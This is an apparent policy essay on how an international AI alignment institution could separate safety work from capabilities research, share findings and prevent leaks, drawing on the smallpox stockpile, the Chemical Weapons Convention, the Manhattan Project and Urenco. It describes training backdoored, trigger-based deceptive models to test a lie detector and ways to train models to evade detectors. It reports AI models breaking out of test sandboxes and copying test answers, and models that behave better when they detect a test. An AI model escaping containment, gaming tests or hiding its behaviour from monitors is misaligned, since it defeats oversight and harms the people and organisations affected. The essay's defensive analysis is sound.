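Some dangers may appear only in stronger models. A lie detector that works on a clumsy liar can fail on a skilful one, so each year researchers will have a sound reason to ask for a model close to the next year's AI to test it on. If the institution always agreed, it would be building stronger AI much as a company does, but if it always refused, it would end up with safety methods for obsolete models.

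Research tools cause a similar problem. An alignment team that wants to compare a hundred versions of a model needs to train them cheaply, and cheaper training is one of the main ways to make AI more capable. Knowledge can also serve both purposes, since researchers who learn how a model stores facts can use this to catch the model lying or to help it remember more.

To settle such cases, reviewers could ask each team to measure how a new method affects both the safety problem and the model's general ability. Asking what the researchers intend isn't enough, because they will nearly always say safety. If a method raises the share of lies that a detector catches from 60% to 80% while the model's score on a coding test stays at 50%, the project is alignment research. If the share of lies caught rises only to 62% while the coding score rises to 65%, the project is mostly capabilities research.

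This test works only for methods that researchers can score, which leaves out much conceptual work. A team could also choose a coding test on which its method happens to make no difference, so the reviewers should choose the tests. The reviewers would also have to accept some gain in ability, because a rule against any gain would exclude much useful alignment work.

### Smallpox: two laboratories and a date that kept moving

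The closest precedent for an approved list of dangerous research projects comes from smallpox. *Smallpox Still Haunts Scientists* estimates that the disease killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. Seventy-five laboratories stored variola, the virus that causes smallpox, in 1975. Governments continued to reduce that number after WHO's member states declared the disease eradicated in 1980, and only two laboratories were left by 1984, according to *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections*. One is at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta. The other was a Soviet laboratory in Moscow, and Russia now keeps its stock at VECTOR, a state research centre in Siberia.

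Some countries destroyed their stocks, and others sent them to another laboratory. The campaign group Third World Network has pointed out that WHO's available records don't distinguish between the two. This makes it hard to check that every stock was accounted for.

WHO first planned to destroy the last smallpox stocks in 1993, according to Grant's *WHO punts on smallpox*. In 1996 WHO's member states set a new date of 30 June 1999 at the World Health Assembly. Until then, the two laboratories could use the virus only to develop diagnostic tests, antiviral drugs and a safer vaccine, according to *Modulating Vaccinia Virus Immunomodulators to Improve Immunological Memory*.

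The laboratories kept the virus past the 1999 date. In 2002 the Assembly let them keep it longer, but its resolution called the arrangement "temporary" and required the research to be "outcome-oriented and time-limited" (World Health Assembly, *Smallpox eradication*). In 2011 it reaffirmed that they should destroy the stocks, but still set no date. In 2024 it endorsed keeping the virus, now also to help against mpox, a related disease. The next review is due by 2029, 36 years after the first date planned for destroying the virus, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*.

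The two laboratories propose projects, an advisory committee of scientists reviews them, and WHO's staff grant permission. Researchers may handle live virus only in the maximum-containment laboratories at the two sites, which WHO inspects every two years. The list of projects is specific. One entry for 2022 covered tests of a single antiviral drug, and another covered research on whether mice could stand in for human patients. When CDC wanted to extend the mouse study, all seven committee members who reviewed the request supported it, and WHO approved it within weeks.

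Ending projects proved harder. WHO (2022) reports that the committee had twice formally advised that work on diagnostics and vaccines no longer needed live virus. Yet at the same meeting, in November 2021, it agreed to continue twelve projects with live virus, six of them for diagnostics or vaccines. The laboratories could answer in part that they used live virus only at the last stage, after preliminary work with related viruses. The pandemic had also delayed projects that WHO had already approved. Three years later, the committee still recommended work on rapid diagnostics, though WHO notes that the committee wanted live virus used as little as possible.

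Officials from both laboratories sit on the committee as permanent representatives. Few other people know the virus as well, so some overlap between the laboratories and the committee is hard to avoid. But an alignment institution could let such experts advise and leave the vote to people whose own projects don't depend on the result.

The programme's goals also changed. In 2018 most of the committee thought that antiviral research still needed live virus, and members wanted a second drug that worked differently from the first, tecovirimat. By 2021 regulators had approved a second drug, and the committee noted that the programme was meeting its objectives. Doctors then found resistance to tecovirimat in a few mpox patients, and the committee recommended developing more drugs. Each step was sensible, and the research benefited mpox patients, but the programme no longer has the date for destroying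 the virus that it started with.

In a statement after the 2011 review, the People's Health Movement and two allied groups argued that the number of approved projects was rising when it should have been falling towards zero.

A clear prohibition can hold up better than a promise to finish. Walgate's *Gene manipulation for variola?* reports that the committee once voted to let researchers insert a fluorescent marker into the virus to speed up drug screening. At the same meeting, according to Miller's *7 recommendations on smallpox*, it proposed letting laboratories around the world work with fragments of up to 20% of the virus's genome. WHO's rules now forbid any genetic engineering of the virus but let other laboratories hold up to 20% of its DNA.

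In June 2014, 16 decades-old vials turned up outside the two laboratories authorised to hold smallpox virus, at a US government site belonging to the National Institutes of Health. Six contained live smallpox virus, including a strain that scientists had not known about. According to Relias Media's *Live smallpox long forgotten at the NIH*, the CDC's director, Tom Frieden, blamed poor inventory control. WHO's inspections of the two authorised laboratories could not have revealed a box forgotten somewhere else. The AI equivalent would be an old copy of a model on a backup drive, which would be easier to make than a vial of virus and probably harder to find.

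WHO had the vials destroyed in front of its own staff, a committee member and other witnesses. An AI institution could also delete dangerous models in front of witnesses, though they could confirm only the deletion of copies they knew about.

The regime has so far survived the United States' withdrawal from WHO, which was completed on 22 January 2026, according to CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). Senator Kaine's office warned in a letter that the withdrawal increased the risk to Americans, because WHO controls research on the virus and governs the inspections. But three months later, CDC let WHO inspectors into the Atlanta laboratory as usual, and WHO says they found nothing that needed immediate correction. Inspections can evidently continue for a while after a country leaves, at least where the host has little to hide and the work has little commercial value. A host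 that let inspectors restrict the world's strongest AI would be giving up far more.

The most useful lesson for an AI institution is that the default determines what happens when people disagree. The Assembly wanted consensus on a date for destroying the virus, so the laboratories kept it while members disagreed. If an alignment project stopped unless reviewers agreed to renew it, disagreement would end the project, and the team would have to justify more time.

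### Chemical weapons: a limit in kilograms

The Chemical Weapons Convention relies more on counting. Its strictest rules cover Schedule 1, a list of chemicals, such as nerve agents, that have few peaceful uses. Under the convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a country may use them only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against chemical weapons. It may hold no more than one tonne in total at any time and acquire no more than one tonne in a year.

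A country that makes these chemicals must normally do so at a single small-scale facility. No reaction vessel there may hold more than 100 litres, vessels larger than 5 litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total, and the production lines must not be set up to run continuously. These limits make it hard to turn the site into a weapons factory.

The treaty makes exceptions for smaller amounts. One other facility may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes, and others may each make up to 10 kilograms a year for research or medicine. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine don't have to declare their production. The country's government approves the facilities. It must describe a new single small-scale facility to the treaty's staff 180 days before work starts, report each year what the site made, and forecast what it will make the next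 year.

Inspectors at the single facility only have to verify that the declared quantities are correct and that the total stays within one tonne. They can do this because chemicals can't be copied. What a site held at the start of the year, plus what it made and received, minus what it used and shipped, must equal what is left. If a site began with 200 grams, made 500, used 300 and shipped 100, it should have 300 grams left. If inspectors find only 250, someone has to account for the missing 50 grams.

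Research has no such balance, because a team can use one idea for two purposes without using any of it up, and no physical measurement shows how much of a laboratory's work was about alignment. The convention's inspectors face a related difficulty at the smaller facilities, where they must also check that quantities match the declared purpose and that nobody diverts the chemical, but they still have a quantity of the chemical to start from.

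Computing time is the best substitute an AI institution has. Ten thousand chips supply 1.68 million chip-hours in a week. If all project records total 1.6 million, the other 80,000 chip-hours went to idle time, faults or unrecorded work, and auditors can ask which. This count can expose a secret training run, but human reviewers would still have to judge whether a recorded project addressed the right question.

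The limits on vessels suggest another safeguard. An institution permitted only to study models could use the slow cables already proposed for enforcing a ban on training in its data centre. Its staff would then have to rebuild the data centre before they could train a leading model, and inspectors could check the cables far more easily than they could judge anyone's intentions.

The 100-gram exception would be harder to copy for AI. A few chips can run a team of AI researchers, as the arithmetic on small clusters showed, so exempting small amounts of computing could leave the institution's most important work unreviewed.

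### One project, from application to renewal

Suppose a team wants to test a lie detector by training a model to deceive people. There is a good reason to do this, though it sounds alarming, because nobody can tell how many lies a detector misses without some models that are known to lie.

In its application, the team says it will train an existing model with 70 billion weights on another 100 million tokens. The finished model will behave normally until a request mentions a certain invented company, and then it will report that a failed safety test succeeded. The team plans to make 20 versions with different triggers and lies, plus a set of honest models to measure false alarms.

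Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so each version needs:

6 × 70 billion × 100 million = 4.2 × 10^19 operations

This project's training run would use about 1/240 of the compute at which MIRI's agreement would start monitoring. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100 chips would finish it in about 45 minutes (12 chip-hours). A limit on training compute would not catch this project, so reviewers have to look at its purpose.

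They would probably first ask whether a smaller model would do, much as smallpox laboratories use related viruses before the real one. They would want the lie to be useless outside the experiment and the models kept off any network. They might also forbid the team's agents to invent new kinds of deception without permission, because an agent rewarded for fooling the detector could become very good at deception. If satisfied, they would grant 1,000 chip-hours for training and testing and set a date for deleting the models in front of witnesses.

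While the project runs, the scheduler counts its chip-hours and the records list each version the team trains. An outside group tests the detector on a few deceptive models of its own, mixed with honest ones, because a detector may do well only on the lies its designers thought of.

Suppose the detector catches all 20 of the team's deceptive models. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of catching 20 in a row is (1 − m)^20, which is still 5% when m is about 14%. So even a perfect score can't rule out that the detector misses one model in seven. To lower that miss rate from 14% to 5%, with the same 5% chance of a perfect score, the team needs the detector to catch all of 59 models. It asks to train 39 more, which takes about 470 chip-hours. The reviewers should agree, because the request follows from the original question and has a clear end.

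The next request is harder to judge. The team wants to repeat the study on the institution's strongest model, in case it lies more skilfully. The reviewers could allow this under tighter security if the model already exists. But if the team wants to train a new and stronger model for the purpose, the reviewers should refuse, because the list of permitted projects doesn't cover it and the member states would have to decide.

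Then the team's agents discover a way to train each version with half the computing power, and the team asks for three months to improve the method. The improvement would save the lie-detector study a few hundred chip-hours, but it could save a company millions in computing costs. The reviewers should refuse the three months, let the team finish its study with the method it has, and record the discovery as a capabilities result, subject to the institution's rules on releasing findings.

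### What drift would look like

A long run of extensions deserves attention. WHO reports that every approved proposal for work with live smallpox virus in 2013–2014 was a request to extend an existing approval. Repeated extensions can be innocent, because good research often takes longer than planned. They are more worrying if the team can't say what result would let it stop, or if reviewers have already said that the need has ended.

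Reviewers should also watch for new reasons to continue old work. Mpox was a good reason to continue smallpox research, but the Assembly had first allowed that research for a different reason. If an alignment project loses its original purpose and quickly gains another, reviewers should ask whether they would approve it as a new project.

The computing records would show other changes. If training new models took 10% of the institution's chip-hours in one year and 30% two years later, while the list of permitted projects stayed the same, somebody would have been interpreting the list more loosely. Growth in a category such as "tools" or "infrastructure" would also be suspicious, because such work serves every project, so no reviewer feels responsible for it. The institution could also run the same tests of general ability on its best model every few months. A rising score would mean the institution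 was making AI more capable, whether or not anyone had approved that.

If the committee never refuses a proposal, it may be failing to screen out capabilities research, though teams may instead have learned which proposals not to submit. Members could test the screening by occasionally having an outsider submit a plausible capabilities project under an alignment title.

### Should the institution also build safer AI?

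Limiting the institution to studying models that others built with today's methods may rule out the most valuable alignment work. Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to develop safer designs, and they mention two possible approaches. One imitates human reasoning so that people can predict the system's limits, and the other separates an AI's model of the world from its planning. Researchers can't tell whether such designs work at a useful level of ability without building them. An institution that isn't allowed to build them may keep finding faults in a kind of AI that it would be better to replace.

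A mandate wider than alignment research could also make countries more willing to join. Hausenloy and colleagues treat shared benefits as a core reason for joining, and a government may not want to give up its companies' best AI in return for research papers. It might also be more honest to widen the mandate openly than to keep a narrow one that staff stretch through exceptions.

A wider mandate that allowed products would, however, add to the pressure to declare the next model safe. Reviewers would also lose the simplest reason to refuse a stronger model, which under a narrow mandate is that building one is outside the institution's purpose. They would instead have to show that the particular model is too dangerous.

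It seems better to start with a narrow mandate and let the members widen it for one named system at a time. MIRI's agreement has a modest version of this, in which its technical body could authorise specialised training runs for narrow safety or medical purposes. For anything more general, the institution would have to describe the design, its expected abilities and the evidence that it was safer than existing models, and four of five members would have to agree. The permission would cover only that system and would lapse if it failed its tests. Members should give the teams building these systems a separate budget of chips, so that alignment projects don't lose computing time whenever a promising new model needs more.

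## Deciding what findings are released, and preventing leaks

In the lie-detector example, the team's agents found a way to train models with half the computing power, and the reviewers told the team to record the discovery but not pursue it. Somebody then has to decide who else may have access to that record, the lie detector, the deceptive models the team built to test it, and the experiments that failed. The institution can't take back a result once other people know it, and a decision to keep a result secret fails if someone on the staff leaks it.

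### How CERN, ITER and MAGIC share results

CERN's founding treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research*, rules out military work and requires that the laboratory's results be "published or otherwise made generally available". According to Pettenati (2005), in *Open Access to research results*, CERN took this as a duty to give the whole world free access to research in its field. Its archive holds papers and theses from laboratories everywhere, going back to 1954.

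The ban on military work and the duty to publish support each other. It is hard for a laboratory to develop weapons in secret if it must publish everything, and without weapons work it has little need for secrecy. An AI institution would also benefit from publishing, because outsiders could then notice if its work drifted towards capabilities research. But some of its results would be dangerous to publish even if its purpose were peaceful.

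The European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States are building ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, and share the project's know-how. ITER says in *Intellectual property* that members grant one another irrevocable, royalty-free licences to use the project's inventions in publicly funded fusion research. Under certain conditions, the same terms apply to older inventions that people bring to the project. ITER also says contracts with suppliers must settle who may see and use what the supplier invents.

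This arrangement suits fusion because each member builds parts of the reactor at home and hopes to build its own power stations later, so much of what it pays for is know-how. But members of an AI institution with a monopoly would have agreed not to build anything similar. An irrevocable licence would also be unwise, because a country that left the treaty could still legally use what it had learned.

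Hausenloy and colleagues' proposal for MAGIC nearly reverses CERN's rule. Reviewers would vet research thoroughly before anyone shared it with other researchers, including those from signatory countries. Many countries would join the moratorium, but only a small group, chosen for expertise, security and some balance of nationalities, would take part in the most advanced research. The institution would check the resulting products, such as medical discoveries, for dangers before releasing them to the other members. It could supply every member at almost no extra cost.

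The three rules differ partly because outsiders could do different things with the knowledge. Someone who reads a CERN paper about a new particle can't do much harm with it. A government that obtained ITER's designs would still need many years and billions of dollars to build a reactor. But a small team that learned a better way to train AI could try it within days, on chips it already owned.

### A safety result that makes AI stronger

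Hausenloy and colleagues want such strict vetting because of cases like their example, a method for getting the same ability from a smaller black box. The method would make MAGIC's own systems easier to understand, but it could also strengthen the largest models outside MAGIC.

Suppose a published method lets a model trained with 10^23 operations match an ordinary model trained with 10^24. A developer outside MAGIC then uses it in a run of just under 10^24 operations, the most that the moratorium allows. If the method works equally well at that size, the new model will be about as capable as an ordinary model trained with 10^25 operations, ten times the limit, and the developer will have broken no law. States would have to lower the limit to 10^23 on the day the paper appeared to keep the same cap on capability.

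Some methods that help small models do little for large ones, so reviewers could test a new method on models of several sizes. If it cuts the computing power needed by a factor of eight at 10^20 operations, four at 10^21 and two at 10^22, it will probably save nothing at 10^23, and publishing it would be fairly safe. If the factor stays at eight throughout, reviewers should assume that the method works on the largest models too. They can't be certain without training a very large model, which would itself be the kind of capabilities research that the mandate forbids.

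The institution could announce that an AI system works and publish its measured limits, while keeping the training method secret. The US government did something similar in August 1945, days after the atomic bombings, when it published the physicist Henry Smyth's account of the Manhattan Project. Smyth left out how to build a bomb, but Soviet scientists translated his account and learned which ways of producing bomb material had worked. Partial disclosure about an AI system would have the same weakness, since competent researchers can often work out a method once they know that it is possible and roughly where to look.

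### Who needs alignment findings if nobody else may build advanced AI?

Even if the monopoly worked perfectly, people outside the institution would need some of its findings, because the plans leave a lot of AI in other hands. Companies would go on selling existing models, and millions of people would still use agents that sometimes deceive them or do things they never asked for. A reliable lie detector would help those people now. Inspectors would also need good tests, because developers have a reason to make a model seem less able than it is.

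Outside scientists would also want the findings. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that in some versions of MAGIC, researchers elsewhere would work on fundamental problems, such as how to read a model's internal workings or prove what it cannot do. Without the institution's findings, they could waste years repeating experiments that had already failed there.

Member governments need the findings most, because they will eventually have to decide whether researchers know enough about alignment to lift the ban or let the institution build something stronger. If they can't see the evidence, they will have to take the word of an institution that might gain a great deal from saying yes.

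People who break the ban would also use the findings, and it is hard to say whether that is good or bad. If a government is going to build strong AI in secret regardless, everybody is safer if that AI stays under control. But fear of losing control may be one of the few things deterring such a government. Reliable alignment methods would remove that fear and probably make the secret AI more useful, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did for chatbots. Someone who mainly worries about AI escaping human control therefore has more reason to favour publication than someone who mainly worries about a dictator with obedient AI.

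### Publish everything, release tools, or wait

Full publication would let thousands of outsiders look for mistakes and would make mandate drift and capture harder to hide. Good researchers might be more willing to join because they could show their work publicly. The main weakness is that full publication would also release the kind of finding that Hausenloy and colleagues describe, which could undo the monopoly that makes the institution possible.

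A more cautious institution would release only tested tools. It might release a lie detector and its measured error rates, but not the method used to build it. This would help users of existing models without teaching anyone to train better ones. However, tools can be hard to separate from methods. A detector that reads a model's internal activity usually works only on that model, so the institution would have to build a new one for every model on the market or teach developers how to do it.

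Developers could also misuse a lie detector by rewarding a model whenever the detector missed one of its lies, which would gradually teach the model to lie in ways it can't detect. To make this harder, the institution could keep the detector on its own computers, return only verdicts, and limit how often each company can request one. Companies would then have to send the institution data about their models' inner workings, which many would refuse to do.

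The strictest policy would keep everything secret until the ban ends. The best argument for it is that an institution that wrongly withholds a finding can still release it the next year, but it can't take back a finding it has published.

Withholding findings until the ban ended would also make the store of secrets more valuable to thieves every year. When the ban ended, developers would receive years of findings at once, with little time to learn how to use them. Secrecy can reveal what it is meant to protect. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, guessed the reason, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start work on a bomb. If an alignment institution published freely and then went silent on one topic, its rivals would know which topic to investigate.

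None of these policies suits every finding, so the institution would do better to sort its findings. Reviewers could already have measured how much a method improves a model's general ability, since the project rules require it. The table shows how they might use that measurement.

| Finding | Who gets it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that a safety method in use fails | The developers who use it, then everyone | After 90 days to fix the problem |
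| A way to examine models that hardly affects their ability | Everyone | After 90 days, unless reviewers object |
| A tested lie detector | Inspectors and outside testers, then developers | Once the outside testers confirm its error rates |
| A cheaper way to train models | Nobody outside the institution | Only if four of five members vote for release |
| Models trained to deceive | Nobody outside the institution | Never; staff delete them after the project |

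The 90-day deadline exists because reviewers will get the blame for releasing something harmful, while few people will hear about a useful result they held back. Without a deadline, they would tend to hold back everything. Reviewers who object should have to give their reasons in writing to auditors from the member states.

Members should also watch the share of findings that stays secret. If it rose from 20% to 80% in two years while the projects stayed the same, that would probably mean the reviewers had become too timid or the projects were really producing capabilities research. It would also be a bad sign if the institution published its successes and kept its failures secret.

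### Staff on loan from member states

Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that a large institution can keep a secret. They note that the US military concealed the nature of the work from 1942 to 1946, although about 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. The project kept its work secret from the public, but not from the Soviet Union, the United States' most important rival after the war.

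Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain in 1933, began passing British bomb research to Soviet intelligence in 1941. In late 1943 he went to the United States with the British mission to the Manhattan Project, and from August 1944 he worked at Los Alamos on implosion, the method of squeezing plutonium with explosives to set off the bomb. In 1945 he gave his courier a detailed description of the design. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and it was close to a copy of that design.

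American officials had accepted Britain's assurance that Fuchs was reliable. When members of a joint institution rely on one another's checks, the institution is only as secure as the most careless member's vetting. A joint security service could check everyone to the same standard, which seems worth the delay for anyone with access to the strongest models.

Theodore Hall, a young American physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union information about the same bomb, independently of Fuchs. Excluding foreign scientists would have kept Fuchs out, but Hall would still have leaked the secret, and the project would have had to do without the rest of the British mission, whose members made real contributions.

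Fuchs spied out of conviction, without the knowledge of the government that had sent him, but a researcher on loan to an AI institution might spy because their government ordered it. Vetting by the home country wouldn't help, since the same government would be behind the spying. The institution could reduce the danger by hiring researchers directly on long contracts, so that they didn't depend on their governments for their next job. Some danger would remain, because a government can still put pressure on a researcher's family.

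### Contractors

Urenco may be the closest precedent for a jointly owned institution with a dangerous technology to protect. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set it up in the early 1970s to enrich uranium for power stations. It does this with centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that can also enrich uranium for bombs.

In 1972 A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took a job with FDO, a Dutch engineering firm that worked for Urenco's partner in the Netherlands. He was fluent in German, and in 1974 his employer had him help translate German documents on an advanced centrifuge. India tested a nuclear device the same year, and Khan offered his services to Pakistan's prime minister. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and a list of the companies that supplied the parts. Pakistan used both to build its enrichment programme, and Khan's network later sold the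 technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

Khan worked for one of Urenco's suppliers, in a job that probably sounded harmless. An AI institution would also depend on outside firms to repair chips, maintain cooling systems, write software and prepare data, and some of their employees would see more than their job titles suggest. The institution should vet those employees and decide what they may read, rather than leaving this to the firms.

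Frits Veerman, a photographer who shared an office with Khan, grew suspicious. He later said that he had warned his superiors and they told him to drop the matter. Whistleblower protections should therefore extend to contractors' employees and let them report directly to the institution.

The list of suppliers spared Pakistan a long search for firms that could make the parts. AI research produces similar knowledge that never appears in a paper, such as which training settings make a large run collapse or which promising ideas proved useless. Reviewers who decide what to keep secret can overlook this knowledge because much of it exists only in chat messages and people's memories.

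Pakistan took years to turn the designs into working centrifuges and didn't conduct its first nuclear tests until 1998, more than two decades after Khan left. That gave other governments time to respond, even if they didn't use it well. A stolen AI model would give them less time because it can run on the day it arrives.

### Staff who leave

People who leave the institution will remember what they learned there, and a good training method may take only a few sentences to explain. Companies would pay a great deal for someone who knew one.

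Copying files leaves traces, but no log records what a researcher tells a new employer. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files on the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with companies in China. According to the indictment, he pasted material into a notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. Google could reconstruct this afterwards.

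MAGIC's scientists would sign strict non-disclosure agreements and could be imprisoned for breaking them. Hausenloy and colleagues would also forbid them to work on similar AI projects after they leave. Even under a complete monopoly, when nobody else could lawfully run such a project, this second rule would matter for companies that train models just below the legal limit, for countries outside the treaty, and for everyone if the ban ended. The treaty would have to override local law in places such as California, where most such clauses are void.

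### How the odds grow with the number of insiders

Suppose each insider has the same small chance, p, of leaking something important in a year, and that all n insiders act independently. One person stays silent with a chance of 1 − p, and all of them stay silent with a chance of (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.1%, the chance of a leak in a given year is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%, with 200 insiders and about 86% with 2,000. It is also about 86% for 200 insiders over ten years, because multiplying the years by ten has the same effect as multiplying the insiders by ten. To keep the yearly chance below 5%, the institution could have no more than 51 insiders. With 2,000 insiders, vetting that cut p to 0.01% would hold the yearly chance to about 18%.

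Nobody knows the true value of p, and the figure of one in a thousand is only an illustration. The independence assumption is also wrong in ways that affect what the institution should do.

A government could order all its nationals on the staff to pass on what they know. Suppose five governments have people inside, and each has a 2% chance of giving such an order in a year. That adds a separate risk of 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6%. With 200 insiders, the chance of an individual leak is 18%, so the total risk becomes 26%. Cutting the staff to 100 would reduce the chance of an individual leak to about 10%, but would not change the risk of a government order. A leak ordered by a government would also do more damage, because dozens of people could combine what they knew. The founders would have to limit what each country's staff can collectively see.

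Insiders also influence one another. Colleagues may notice when someone starts copying files, which makes a leak less likely. But a whole team that loses faith in its director may decide together to go public. And p can rise as the staff shrinks, because each remaining person knows more and foreign spies can concentrate on fewer people.

The formula works even less well for AI agents. A thousand copies of one model are more like one insider than a thousand, because an outsider who finds a message that tricks one copy into revealing secrets can probably trick the others with the same message.

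### Theft of the weights

With stolen weights, a rival has the finished system and doesn't need to build one with the help of leaked methods. The security researchers Lahav and Nevo add in *The AI Security Landscape* that a thief could get around the developer's safety measures, and they urge developers to prepare for attacks by states. Both worked on RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that each should be able to stop.

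| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources that RAND assumes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | About ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | About 100 experts, a year, up to $10 million |
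| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

An institution with a monopoly on the strongest AI would be a top-priority target from its first day, so it would need SL5. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach that level, and that doing so would take years and help from national security agencies. That help would make it easier for the strongest member state to gain control of the institution. Founders who open the institution before it reaches SL5 should begin with models that would do limited harm if stolen. They should also assume that any model that spent months on a company's less secure computers may already have been copied by thieves.

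If the members chose a network of three laboratories to guard against capture, all three would have to meet the same security standard, because thieves would target the weakest.

The institution's AI could also escape, or send something out, without any human thief. InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) recounts such failures at several companies that year. Anthropic examined more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real companies, because a testing partner had mistakenly left its system connected to the internet. Two of those companies learned of the break-in only from Anthropic. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the limits of its test environment and copied the answers from the software site GitHub.

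Three cases in 141,000 runs is one in 47,000. At that rate, an institution that ran 5,000 experiments a week would have five or six break-ins a year. The comparison is crude, because those runs tested hacking skills and most alignment experiments would not. But even a very low failure rate is too high when agents run thousands of experiments.

### Isolation, and what it costs

Break-ins of this kind led several hundred scientists to publish *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) in October. An early copy lists 420 names, among them Yoshua Bengio and the Stanford computer scientist Dan Boneh, and InfoCom counted 499 a few days later. The signatories make three requests:

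- Organisations that develop, deploy or test AI with hacking skills should immediately adopt containment they can rely on, and should at first keep such models off the internet by default.
- Governments and experts should help to set up an international body that writes standards for safely giving AI more access than full isolation allows. It would also keep a record of containment failures.
- Organisations should have to report security incidents that involve such failures to this body, which would eventually make them public.

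CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* notes that Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, did not sign the call. He has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures and provide little evidence about existential danger. The signatories partly agree. They accept that the incidents can be seen as an irresponsible lapse in ordinary security practice, but think the world needs both better containment and better alignment. The disagreement hardly matters for someone designing a secure laboratory, because both sides would want the engineering fixed.

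The body the signatories want would set standards and collect reports but run no AI itself. It would complement a sanctioned institution, which badly needs outside investigators because a laboratory with a monopoly would be tempted to hide an AI's escape that might lead to the loss of its mandate. Prompt publication could teach attackers or other AI systems how the escape worked, so it makes sense to report an incident to the body at once and to the public after staff have fixed the weakness.

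MAGIC would go further than the letter and permanently disconnect its sensitive systems from outside networks. This is easier for an alignment laboratory than for a company because the laboratory has no customers to serve. Staff could bring in papers and software once a week through a one-way data link. But Hausenloy and colleagues also say that researchers would not all have to move to one site, since they can do this kind of work remotely. Remote researchers would need a connection that an isolated network can't have, so MAGIC would have to give up either isolation or remote work for its most sensitive projects.

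Isolation also limits what researchers can learn. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) points out that internet access can make tests more realistic. This matters for alignment because a model that detects a fake environment may behave better there than in a real one. The institution could build a large simulated internet, but it would have to check whether its models can distinguish it from the real one, and it might sometimes have to accept less certain results.

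Reports still have to leave an isolated building, and a slow outgoing line can carry them while making it impractical to steal a model's weights. The weights of DeepSeek's V4 Pro take up about 800 gigabytes. If the only outgoing line carried 100 megabytes a day, enough for about a thousand long reports, a thief would need about 22 years to send the weights out. Over an ordinary fast line of 10 gigabits per second, the same theft would take under 11 minutes. Insurance Journal reports that OpenAI wants its monitoring to alert safety teams within 30 minutes when its strongest unreleased models do something worrying. That would be a real improvement for catching misbehaviour, but it would be too slow to stop someone from copying the weights out over a fast line.

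A slow outgoing connection would not stop someone from carrying out the same 800 gigabytes on a memory card the size of a fingernail. Guards would have to search people at the door, and engineers would have to remove or seal the machines' ports. Attackers can also get malicious software into an isolated site. Around 2010, the Stuxnet worm reached Iran's isolated enrichment plant at Natanz, probably on portable drives, and wrecked about a thousand centrifuges of a type derived from the designs Khan took.

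### Compartments and bans on later jobs

Hausenloy and colleagues would divide MAGIC's scientists into compartments, where people see only what their own project needs, and would add background checks and monitoring of their private lives. Compartments limit how much one person can give away, but they don't make a leak less likely. If 200 insiders work in ten groups of 20, each group has about a 2% chance of a leak in a year at the earlier value of p, and the chance that at least one group leaks is still 18%. But if a rival needed the secrets of three particular groups to build anything, and people leaked independently, its chance of getting all three in a year would be about one in 125,000.

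Separating researchers into compartments, so that each knows only about their own work, restricts the exchange of ideas. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted strict compartments everywhere. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, insisted that his scientists had to discuss each other's problems, and he held regular meetings for them. Klaus Fuchs, who was spying for the Soviet Union, could learn about work beyond his own at these meetings. But the meetings probably also helped the laboratory finish the bomb sooner, so it's hard to call the decision to hold them a mistake from the Americans' point of view.

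An alignment institution has a special reason to keep discussion open, since one group may find that a model hides its abilities from a test that another group relies on. Reviewers could divide the work by how dangerous it is instead of by topic. Everyone inside could read about how models fail, but only a few could read about methods that make models more capable or have access to full sets of weights. Most researchers could run experiments on a model without being able to copy it.

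The main difficulties with banning researchers from related work after they leave are the cost and the effect on their careers. Suppose 20 of 200 researchers leave each year and the institution pays each of them $1 million a year to stay out of related work for two years. It would be paying about 40 people at any time, or $40 million a year. That is an eighth of what 10,000 H100 chips would cost at 2025 prices, so the institution could probably afford it.

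The damage to careers is harder to repair. Two years is a long time in AI research, and young scientists who have published nothing might return to find that nobody knows their work. It would be sensible to apply the ban only to people who have seen methods on the secret list, and to let everyone else leave freely with a published record. A ban also can't stop a determined person from talking to a friend, so it works better against companies that recruit openly than against spies.

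### Noticing a leak

American codebreakers exposed Fuchs only in 1949, when they deciphered Soviet messages that pointed to him. He confessed in January 1950, more than four years after he had described the bomb to the Soviets. An AI institution would need to detect a leak much sooner, because a rival could put leaked findings to use within weeks.

The institution could plant marks that help trace leaks. Auditors might give each member state's staff a slightly different version of a secret report, each with a harmless but recognisable detail, such as an odd choice of training setting. If that detail turned up in a model elsewhere, they would know roughly who had leaked the report. They could also train a model to give an unusual answer to one secret question, then ask suspicious models on the open market the same question. A careful thief might remove such marks, so not finding them would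 be only weak evidence that nothing had leaked.

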